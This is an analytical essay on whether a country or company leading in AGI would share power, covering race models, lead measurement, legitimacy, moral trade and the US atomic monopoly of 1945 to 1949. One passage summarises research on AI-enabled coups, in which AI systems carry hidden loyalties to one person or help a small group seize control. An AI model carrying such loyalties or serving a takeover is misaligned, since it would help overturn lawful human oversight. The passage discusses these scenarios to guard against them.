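The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the rest, because dominance might require a very large gap in capability. If we numbered the levels of capability, a country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who favour racing often imagine instead that AI will reach some level at which its owner can defeat anyone with a weaker system.

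Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a frontrunner might never gain a decisive lead. Extra computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller improvements, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Rivals can steal models, copy them or sabotage the frontrunner's data centres. Slow progress in robotics could also limit how fast AI can build drones and other weapons.

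They use a table of illustrative payoffs to show how this affects the decision to race. A country gets 3 if both countries hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Doubt about dominance lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3. A country that expects its rival to hold back then does equally well whether it races or not, but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. With these numbers, the doubt weakens the case for racing but doesn't give a country a reason to stop.

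Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that the United States could fall behind in one or two ordinary military technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and still keep the balance of power, but that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. A paper from OpenAI gives an example of how this could happen. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress at the old rate by 2040. The newest American submarines, designed to serve for decades, could be obsolete before the last of them went on patrol.

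The best reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that AI may speed up AI research. Sytsma cites estimates that improvements in AI software have recently had the same effect as doubling computing power every six months, and that automated research could make this three to six times faster. At four times the speed, a three-month lead would equal two doublings instead of half of one. Even if the laggard automated its research three months later and stayed three months behind, the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities would be much wider than before.

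Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country can dominate others with its AI only if it controls that AI, and that an intelligence explosion would make losing control more likely. This is a good reason to fear an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that rivals would keep up. A frontrunner that trusted its own safety work could accept this argument and still expect to dominate.

It is also uncertain how much of the extra speed would turn into a lasting lead. To set the upper limit for λx, Sytsma assumed for simplicity that rivals would copy or match three quarters of the extra speed. Nobody has measured the actual share, though a frontrunner's confidence may depend on it.

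### How quickly rivals followed in 2026

By most measures, rivals are not falling further behind the United States in AI, at least when the gap is measured in months. They probably would be if the American lead were already reinforcing itself. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, whose weights the developers keep private. The analysis *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at nearly ten months in December 2024 and about two to three and a half months since it narrowed.

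*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, just after the other analysis found it was largest. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on tests that developers could not see in advance, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, so those scores may make followers look closer than they are. A frontrunner could therefore find evidence for whichever view of its lead it preferred.

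The rankings also change quickly. In July, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Moonshot's new model could reduce the American lead to weeks. In October, its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ahead of the main models from OpenAI and Google (53 each) and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58), according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). If the scores are comparable, the United States regained much of its lead within six weeks.

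The same thing happened in December 2024, when, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 almost exactly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a score of 94.1 against 95.5. Followers keep reaching the level that the leaders had some months earlier, while the leaders move on. No rival has clearly overtaken the frontrunner, but its lead might disappear within months if it stopped advancing. Some companies find it harder to keep up. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's.

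Theft could shorten the lag further. *Against racing to AGI* describes five security levels, the highest of which would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. In 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three and did not expect them to reach the top levels within months. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, and a Chinese government that fell behind would have the same incentive.

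Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in, by training their own system on its answers. The frontrunner could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then earn less money and learn less from its users. In Sytsma's model, income and learning from users are among the things that could make its lead permanent. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, which open-weight developers have trouble collecting when other people run their models.

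A rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Segal's figures for May 2025 put China's AI computing power at about a fifth of the United States' total, so China could run only about a fifth as many copies of the same system. In Sytsma's terms, theft would close the gap in quality but not in hardware. The hardware gap depends partly on the frontrunner's choices. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) said in September that the United States still had major decisions to make about China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Tighter controls might prolong the lead, but they would also give China more reason to build its own chip industry.

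### Whether a frontrunner would want its lead measured

Inspectors whom both sides trusted could remove some of this doubt by measuring the gap, but knowing the gap might make the race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a risky military technology. As in the older model from Armstrong and colleagues, each state chooses how much performance to give up for safety, and an unsafe winner causes a disaster that hurts both.

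In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the state with the better performance doesn't always win. A variable called decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead in performance matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 5, and a 73 percent chance when m is 10. The researchers compare races in which states know neither state's research ability, only their own, or both.

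Learning the true gap can make a race safer if the two states are far apart. The laggard sees that it would probably lose even if it cut corners on safety, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. But if the states are close, each can overtake the other by being slightly less safe, so both take more risks. If the better performer always wins, the result is the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a smaller lead makes the leader less careful.

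In the main example given by Emery-Xu and colleagues, knowing the gap makes both states safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and puts them in more danger when it is higher. They think decisiveness tends to rise as a project nears its goal, because developers by then know what to do. A frontrunner that wanted a safe race should therefore welcome measurement of the gap early on but be wary of it near the end.

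Both effects occurred during the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials believed they were behind and hurried to build their own. When they discovered the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By pretending to be ahead, the Soviet Union had provoked the United States into taking the lead. Showing a real lead can also provoke a rival. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite about four months later. These cases illustrate the model but are too few to test it.

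A frontrunner can also take needless risks because it doesn't know how far ahead it is. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to make one. Better information might not have stopped the project, though, since it kept taking risks after Germany had clearly lost the race.

The model leaves out bargaining, where measurement could be more useful. Suppose the frontrunner thinks its lead is 70 percent likely to be decisive, while the laggard thinks it is 30 percent likely. With conflict costs of 0.05 each, their estimates are too far apart for a deal. A trusted measurement that settled the question would let them make a deal, whatever the result. If they split the savings from avoiding a contest equally, the frontrunner would expect about 0.82 from measuring first, compared with 0.77 from a contest.

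If both sides agreed on 70 percent, they could make a deal without measuring anything. A frontrunner with moderately diminishing returns would then prefer not to measure, because measuring would replace a guaranteed 0.82 with a gamble between 0.95 and 0.50. It would accept as little as about 0.80 to avoid that gamble.

Refusing to be measured could also hurt the frontrunner. The laggard might conclude that the lead was small, since a frontrunner with a large lead would want to prove it. The frontrunner might have other reasons to refuse, such as fear that inspectors would learn its methods, but it would have trouble convincing the laggard that those were its real reasons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives makes miscalculation more likely, which is a reason to accept some measurement despite these risks. But even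 a perfect comparison of models would not show whether the lead could bring dominance or how long it would last.

### When the lead is fading

Doubt about a lead makes a settlement more attractive, but a frontrunner that knows its lead is fading may want to use it at once. Suppose the laggard is sure to catch up within two years, after which each side would have an even chance of winning a contest and they would settle for half each. The commitment problem would undermine any deal signed today that gave the frontrunner more than half, because the laggard could demand new terms once it caught up.

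If the frontrunner waits, it can expect a payoff of 0.50. If it acts now and its lead is 70 percent likely to be decisive, it can expect about 0.77. If conflict reduces its payoff by 0.05, it does better to act now as long as the lead is more than about 11 percent likely to be decisive. It can therefore gain, on average, by acting now even if it thinks its lead is probably an illusion.

This gamble is much less attractive when a contest would do the frontrunner more damage. If the laggard had nuclear weapons and a contest would reduce the frontrunner's payoff by 0.30, the frontrunner would have to think its lead at least 67 percent likely to be decisive for acting to make sense.

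The evidence from 2026 gives the United States little reason to hurry, because rivals that stay a few months behind are not about to catch up. That could change if China stole the best American model or got around the chip controls. American leaders might then decide they had to use their advantage before they lost it, even if they were not sure it was decisive.

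## Legitimacy and the moral reasons for sharing

Even a frontrunner sure of a lasting lead might share power because it wants people to accept its rule, or because it thinks it ought to. Either reason would be an exception to the fourth premise of the argument for refusal, that a bargain gives the frontrunner nothing else it needs.

### Being accepted as rightful and being rightful

A ruler has legitimacy when the people subject to their authority accept it as rightful. Legitimacy depends on what those people believe, but their belief does not settle the moral question of whether the ruler has a right to rule. Many subjects of absolute monarchs believed that God had chosen their king, but few people today would say that this gave him the right to rule. Conversely, a frontrunner could govern fairly and still be hated.

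People in different countries judge legitimacy by different standards. In Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters between political scientists, Henry Nau notes that some early modern European states justified their use of force by Catholicism and others by Protestantism. An AI-led order that seemed legitimate to most Americans could look like conquest to most Chinese people.

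A selfish frontrunner would only need people to believe that its rule was rightful. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could get others to disarm through very effective propaganda about global unity. If the result were a fair and representative world government, he is not sure there would be a convincing moral objection. One objection is that people have not really agreed if they could not have resisted the persuasion. But a frontrunner this persuasive could gain acceptance without sharing power.

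### Winners that limit their own power

Without such propaganda, a ruler usually has to give people something in return for their acceptance. This can be worthwhile, because people who accept a government need less policing and are less likely to overthrow it.

Suppose a frontrunner that rules by force keeps 85 percent of world output after paying its guards, and has a 2 percent chance of losing power each year. It would stay in power for 50 years on average and collect 42.5 years' worth of output. If it gave away 30 percent, needed no guards and halved the yearly risk, it would stay in power for 100 years on average and collect 70 years' worth. With these numbers, even a completely selfish ruler should prefer to rule by consent.

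The political scientist John Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2000), applies similar reasoning to countries that win major wars. A victorious country can dominate the others, go home and leave them to their disputes, or set up institutions that limit how it uses its power, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. Weaker countries accept an order that favours the winner because the rules protect them from both domination and abandonment. He compares this to a constitution, under which the loser of an election can accept defeat because the winner cannot take everything permanently. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, quotes Ikenberry's description of stable orders as having "low returns to power and high returns to institutions."

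Ikenberry's main example is the United States after the Second World War. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods economic institutions, and signed a security treaty with Japan. He thinks these arrangements help explain why so few countries tried to counterbalance American power after the Cold War, although the United States was further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been for three centuries. He also thinks the arrangements reassured Soviet leaders enough that they accepted a united Germany inside NATO.

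Ikenberry expects a settlement like this to be easier when the winner is further ahead, because a dominant country can do without some short-term gains and weaker countries are especially keen to restrain it. In the bargaining models, a bigger lead makes the frontrunner less willing to share, but Ikenberry's winner expects its advantage to shrink. Nau quotes him describing it as "sitting on a declining power base," which gives it reason to lock in favourable rules while it is still strong. A frontrunner whose AI lead kept growing would not have this reason to share power.

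A frontrunner with a fading lead could use Ikenberry's strategy instead of attacking before its rivals catch up. This would work only if the institutions kept protecting the frontrunner after it lost its lead.

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises much of Ikenberry's *After Victory* but doubts that institutions can restrain the strongest country. According to Nau, he argues that they "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states." If the strongest country controls an institution, only weaker members are bound by it, and otherwise the strongest country can ignore it. Schweller thinks America's allies trusted it because they shared its values and saw little sign that it wanted to conquer them. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, considers the Iraq War as a test of his argument. The war seems to support Schweller's doubts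 about institutions, since the United States invaded in 2003 without a new authorisation from the UN Security Council.

In the exchange of letters, Robert Jervis accepts that leaders will break an institution's rules when they think their vital interests require it. But he argues that the institution may already have changed what they want and what they can do. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, for example, partly because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. An international AI authority might similarly leave a frontrunner without the secret data centres it would need to go ahead alone. But this would probably take years, and a rapid jump in AI capabilities might not leave enough time.

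### Giving people the vote to prevent a revolution

Elites inside a country have sometimes given up power because they feared an uprising. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that fear of revolution led the rich in nineteenth-century Europe to give the vote to poorer people, who could use it to tax them. In their account, the rich had no other way to make a believable promise to share their wealth.

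Unrest comes and goes. If the rich hand out money during unrest, they can stop once it ends, and the poor know this. Votes give the poor some control over taxes in quiet years too.

Suppose a revolution would permanently give the poor 30 percent of national income, but they can organise one only in one year out of ten. If the rich share only in those years, the poor will get about 10 percent on average, even if the rich hand over everything each time. The poor will therefore demand a more lasting concession, such as the vote. If they could revolt every second year, the rich could satisfy them with 60 percent of income in those years and still refuse them the vote. In this model, an occasional threat of revolution is more likely to lead to democracy than a constant one, which the rich can meet with welfare payments.

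The main criticism is that elites may not have extended the vote out of fear of revolution. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many members of the British elite wanted a wider electorate for their own benefit. Politicians could win over a small electorate with favours to individuals, but to win over a large one they had to offer things that helped everyone, such as clean water and sewers. If this is right, a ruling group might share power without being threatened, because it disliked how its own members were competing for favours.

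Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model also assumes that the rich cannot take the vote back. In practice, elites in many countries have done so through coups, which Acemoglu and Robinson included in later models. A frontrunner with an AI-controlled army might find it easier to take the vote back than past elites did.

### When rulers no longer need people

Even dictators have depended on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce what the government taxes. All of these people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, for instance, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

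Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could secretly build such loyalty into systems that the government later relies on. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into military computers.

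AI would also make obedience more uniform. If a coup needs ten military units, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of obeying, all ten will obey only about 35 percent of the time. If copies of a single AI model commanded all ten, they would probably all obey or all refuse, and the coup's chance of success could be close to 90 percent. But this uniformity could also protect a country, because a model trained to refuse unlawful orders would refuse them in every unit. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems this way and checking them for hidden loyalties.

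If rulers no longer need people's cooperation, consent is worth much less to them. In the earlier example, suppose AI guards cost 1 percent of output and reduce the yearly risk of losing power to 0.1 percent, whether or not people accept the ruler. After paying for the guards, the ruler would collect 990 years' worth of output by force, but only 690 by consent, which also requires giving away 30 percent. AI could also remove the threat of revolution that leads elites to share power in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. A government that gets its income from machines would not need to keep its citizens willing to work.

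Consent would still be valuable if the frontrunner did not trust its AI guards. A leader who worried about misaligned AI might keep human soldiers and officials, and would then need their support. Some rulers also want people to admire them, although praise given out of fear might satisfy them.

### While the frontrunner is still building its lead

A frontrunner needs a lot of human help before it reaches that point. Engineers can join a rival or leak its plans, voters can elect politicians who block its data centres, and allied countries can stop supplying the machines used to make its chips.

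The staff of an AI company can be very powerful. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. This shows that the board, though formally in charge of a leading laboratory, could not run it without the staff. It doesn't show that staff would restrain a leader, since these employees used their power to bring one back.

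Suppose a frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning with the support of its staff and allies, and a 75 percent chance without it. If it values each additional percent of what is at stake equally, keeping their support is worth up to 15 percent of the total, far more than most companies pay in wages. But the staff might be content with money and the allies with cheap access to AI, and the frontrunner could provide both without giving up control.

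Their bargaining power will also shrink as AI does more of the work. They would therefore do best to ask early for something that will still restrain the frontrunner once it no longer needs them, such as AI systems that refuse illegal orders and controls that no single executive can override. A promise of fair treatment after victory would be much less useful, because they might have no way to enforce it.

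### Why a winner might hold back

In the cases discussed so far, the frontrunner shares power only to get something in return. Bostrom gives several other reasons why a human organisation with a decisive lead might not use it to take full control.

Diminishing returns would normally stop a country from risking all its territory for a 10 percent chance of becoming ten times larger. People also often don't try to get the best possible outcome. They may stop when things are good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or act as they think someone in their position should. A president who believes that presidents leave office when their terms end may do so without calculating what they could gain by staying.

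Uncertainty could also hold them back. Revolutions often fail to achieve what their leaders promised, so a cautious group may hesitate to do something unprecedented that it cannot undo. The members also have to worry about each other. If 60 people in a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could later push out the remaining 25. Each of the original 100 may therefore prefer to keep the old rules. Conquest could also kill a great many people, cost a great deal of money, and be a grave moral wrong.

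Advanced AI could weaken many of these restraints. Good advice from AI would reduce uncertainty, and a leader with an AI workforce would need fewer human conspirators. Bostrom notes that taking over would be much more tempting if a country could disarm all the others without killing anyone. The frontrunner's restraint would then depend mainly on what its leaders wanted and which acts they refused to commit. People with strong scruples about power might also be less likely to win the contest.

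Refraining from conquest would let the laggards keep what they have, but it would not give them a share of the new wealth AI creates.

### Doubts about one's own values

A frontrunner might share power because it could be wrong about what is worth doing with that power. Suppose it is 60 percent confident in its own moral view and 40 percent confident in another. If returns diminish moderately (a = 0.5 in the earlier formula), it should devote about 69 percent of its resources to its own view and 31 percent to the other. If returns do not diminish, it should devote everything to its own view.

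But the frontrunner could make this division without giving anyone else power, or keep all the resources until it was more certain. Doubt about its values is a reason to share power only if the frontrunner expects others to notice mistakes it would miss, or fears that it will stop looking for mistakes once nobody can challenge it.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to doubt the hope that superintelligent advisers would lead even a dictator to the right values. Politicians usually choose advisers who already agree with them, and ask those advisers how to carry out their plans rather than whether their basic aims are wrong. A ruler might do the same with AI, or refuse to follow its conclusions because they seemed too strange. People who start with slightly different values could also end up with very different ones after a lot of reflection.

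Sharing power widely makes it more likely that someone with good values will have some of it. Suppose one person in a thousand has such values. A randomly chosen ruling group of ten has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, while a group of ten thousand is almost certain to. Such a small minority could have a large effect if it were able to trade with everyone else.

### Moral trade

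In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines the term as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views." In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the global poor. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

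Moral trade can also help people with opposite aims. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to campaign for it. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

A frontrunner could make similar trades with laggards. For example, it might agree to treat animals well if another country protected religious sites that the frontrunner cared about. But Ord explains that each side compares a trade with what would happen without it. A frontrunner about to control everything would have little reason to trade with a country that would soon have nothing. Moral trade can make an existing division of power more valuable to everyone involved, but it gives a frontrunner much less reason to divide power in the first place.

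A well-meaning frontrunner might also have a reason not to share power because others could use it to make threats. Forethought describes a case in which Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. A frontrunner that cared about suffering might fear similar blackmail if it shared power.

### Why generosity could be cheap

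The frontrunner might be generous without expecting anything back, because giving away a small share of its wealth could do a lot of good. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, 0.1 percent of it would equal today's entire economy. That could pay for excellent healthcare, housing and education for everyone alive.

Suppose a frontrunner cares about everyone else only 1 percent as much as it cares about its own projects, and 0.1 percent of all resources would satisfy 90 percent of everyone else's wants. Even if it valued resources for its own projects linearly, it would value giving that 0.1 percent away nine times as much as keeping it. It should still give it away if it cared about everyone else only a little more than a thousandth as much as its own projects.

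The same reasoning applies to moral views that need few resources. In Forethought's example, one group wants only our galaxy and another wants all the rest, so a frontrunner in the second group could satisfy the first by giving up one galaxy out of billions. A small share would do much less for groups with linear preferences, which would be almost as dissatisfied with 0.1 percent as with nothing.

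### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives another argument for spreading power widely. A moral public good, such as an end to extreme poverty, is something that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it. Each person may care too little to pay for it alone, but everyone could prefer that they all pay.

In Forethought's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it to run simulations of themselves or to create something that everyone values, such as societies of happy people. Each values these simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, so each would choose simulations if acting alone. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes each of them a thousand times better off.

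This is a strong argument for sharing power from the point of view of the million people, but not from a frontrunner's. If a galaxy full of simulations is worth 1 to its owner, a frontrunner that took all million galaxies could get 1,000,000. If it shared them equally and everyone cooperated, it would get only 1,000. It should agree in advance to share only if it thought its chance of winning everything was below one in a thousand.

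The argument also requires power to be spread very widely. In this example, the shared good is worth contributing to only if more than a thousand people do so, so a deal between two rulers would achieve nothing. An agreement among many people might still leave foreigners out. Someone who valued a benefit to their own nation a hundred times as much as one to all humanity would rather cooperate with a billion fellow citizens than with ten billion people worldwide.

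People would also have to stop each other from keeping their money while others paid for shared goods. Governments do this today by collecting taxes. Forethought is less optimistic about voluntary contracts or social pressure, so it favours spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for.

A single ruler would sometimes devote more resources to shared goods than a large group would. Suppose there are a million galaxies, and each person wants one for personal use and would devote any others to the shared good. A sole ruler would devote 999,999 galaxies to it, while a million people who each owned one and could not coordinate would devote none. Coordination often solves this problem, but Forethought finds that with some preferences, a sole ruler could contribute more than even a well-coordinated population. If people always devote a fixed fraction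 of their wealth to shared goods, spreading power does not change the total.

Forethought also discusses a more speculative reason for a sole ruler to be generous, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe may contain many decision-makers who reason in similar ways. If so, a ruler who chooses to fund goods that everyone values gains some evidence that the others will do the same. A ruler who counts this as a benefit of the choice could have reason to fund such goods without sharing power with anyone on Earth.

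### Gifts that leave the frontrunner in control

Most of these moral reasons support giving people resources, which a frontrunner can do while keeping all its power. But a generous ruler can change their mind or have a less generous successor. If power changes hands every 20 years and each new ruler has a 95 percent chance of continuing the gift, the gift has about a 28 percent chance of lasting 500 years.

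People who depend on such a gift therefore have good reason to want control over it. A vote might not be enough. Forethought points out that under majority rule, the majority could ban things that matter little to it but a great deal to a minority. A small country would be safer with its own territory and computing power.

Giving others this control could harm the frontrunner much more than giving up the resources themselves. A country that received even 0.1 percent of a vastly larger world economy might use it to build biological weapons or a dangerous AI. The frontrunner might therefore be happy to pay for the country's hospitals but still insist on inspecting its laboratories and controlling its computers.

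## What frontrunners have done: the American atomic monopoly and the AI lead of 2026

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. In that time, it considered sharing control of the bomb with the Soviet Union and made an offer that the Soviet Union rejected, but it never used its monopoly to stop Soviet scientists from building their own. In 2026, American AI companies had a much smaller lead over their Chinese rivals, and the companies and the US government argued in public about what to do with it. Leaders in both cases left a good record of their stated reasons, which may not have been their real ones.

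### Stimson's proposal

On 11 September 1945, Henry Stimson, the retiring US Secretary of War, sent President Truman a memorandum proposing that the United States consult Britain and then approach Moscow directly. The United States would offer to stop making and improving atomic bombs if the other two countries did the same. It would also lock away the bombs it had, provided that nobody would use one unless all three governments agreed. That condition would have given Stalin a veto over the use of American bombs, so Stimson was proposing to share power.

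Stimson expected the American lead to end. He wrote that whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered much less than whether it would be a willing partner once it had one. He thought Soviet distrust would grow if the United States kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September and split. Dean Acheson, the acting Secretary of State, supported a direct approach. James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, said the bomb belonged to the American people and compared concessions to the appeasement of Hitler. Truman never made Stimson's offer. In October he told reporters that the United States would keep the engineering know-how to itself, and in November he agreed with the British and Canadian leaders to refer the question of control to the United Nations.

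### How long officials expected the monopoly to last

General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to catch up. He thought so partly because the United States and Britain had bought up most of the known high-grade uranium ore, and he doubted that the Soviet Union had much of its own. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised American wartime research, had told Stimson in September 1944 that a country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four years.

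The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Spies had given it the American design, a possibility Groves had not allowed for. But even in July 1949, the CIA gave the middle of 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

Groves's error made it seem that the United States had much more to lose by sharing than it did. Suppose an international authority would have needed five years to take over the world's atomic plants. By Groves's estimate, the United States would have given up fifteen years of monopoly by agreeing to this. In fact it would have given up nothing, because its monopoly would have ended before the authority was ready. The episode fits the research on overconfidence, although officials also had a good estimate that they could have believed.

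### A plan for joint ownership

In early 1946, Acheson led a committee to work out what the United States should propose. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, chaired its panel of technical advisers, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the government published in March, concluded that promises not to build bombs, checked by inspectors, would not be enough. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge how its owners intended to use it.

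The report proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do only safe work, such as medical research. An inspector who found a nationally owned enrichment plant would have proof of a violation, whatever the owners said it was for.

The authority would also spread its plants among countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, and all of them would need perhaps a year to produce bombs. Each side could therefore have rearmed if the other cheated, so the plan didn't depend on the United States keeping a promise after it had won. A laggard in AI would have a similar safeguard if it kept part of the world's computing power on its own soil.

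This plan would have ended the American monopoly, but not immediately. The report left the timing to negotiators and allowed American factories to keep making bombs for some time after the authority began work.

### Which side would go first

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American offer to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but insisted on swift punishment for violators, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. He also stated more firmly that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how only once the system of control was working.

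Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko answered with a different one five days later.

| Issue | Baruch's plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | The United States keeps them until controls work | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Mines and dangerous plants | An international authority owns or manages them | Each country keeps its own |
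| Checks | International inspectors | None at first; the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections in 1947 |
| Punishment | No country can veto it | National laws, with the Security Council veto unchanged |

Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, and then waited for Washington to keep its word. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Both sides faced a commitment problem, and the Soviet Union made it worse by secretly rushing to build its own bomb throughout the talks.

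Acheson thought the clause on punishment would wreck any chance of Soviet agreement and add nothing useful. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and other countries could choose to fight regardless of the voting rules. But most members of the United Nations were then friendly to the United States, so without a veto, the Soviet Union could have faced a UN-approved war arranged by its main rival.

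The UN commission backed the American approach at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the talks deadlocked in 1948.

The United States was also reluctant to share power with Britain, its ally. It shared power while it needed British help, then negotiated to take that power back once it needed much less. In 1943, when British scientists were helping to build the bomb, Roosevelt agreed not to use it against anyone without British consent. In 1946 Congress severely restricted the sharing of atomic secrets with any country. In 1947 leading senators were shocked to learn of Britain's veto, and in January 1948 Britain gave it up in return for some technical information.

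### Why the United States neither shared the bomb nor used it

Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. This is good evidence that distrust kept him from giving up the bomb early. Baruch reportedly told a colleague that America could get what it wanted by insisting, because it had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not have one for a long time. That remark comes close to the argument for refusing to share power. But no known document shows Truman or his advisers weighing the value of a bargain against the value of winning, so historians can only infer that they did.

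Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have worked. David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman offered. Barton Bernstein, writing in the 1970s, put more weight on American unwillingness to give up an advantage. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that the discovery of Soviet atomic spying in early 1946 helped turn Washington against real international control. If Holloway is right, the United States lost little by refusing, because the Soviet Union would probably have cheated or refused anyway. A direct approach to the Soviets in September 1945 might still have made the later contest less dangerous.

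Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country it did not fully trust. Truman seems never to have considered this seriously.

An attack on the Soviet Union might not have worked. The United States had about 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Red Army was still in central Europe. In May 1949, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. They estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They thought the Soviet government would probably keep fighting and its army could still advance into western Europe.

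The United States therefore had a monopoly on the bomb, but probably not a decisive lead in Bostrom's sense. Its experience is weak evidence of what a government would do if it could disarm every rival with few losses.

Moral objections are also on record, but most date from after the Soviet test. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, said a surprise attack on the Soviet Union would be repugnant to many Americans, and Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September. By then an attack would have been more dangerous, so these statements don't show how much morality mattered while the United States was safe from retaliation.

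The same government was willing to share power in other fields. It was setting up NATO and the economic institutions that Ikenberry regards as a form of strategic restraint. These brought in allies whose help it wanted and left it in sole control of its bombs.

### What AI leaders say a lead is for

The fullest account of why an American lead in AI matters is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026 that describes two ways the next two years could go. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from training their systems on the outputs of American models. Democracies then hold a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, the United States does neither, and Chinese developers catch up or pull ahead.

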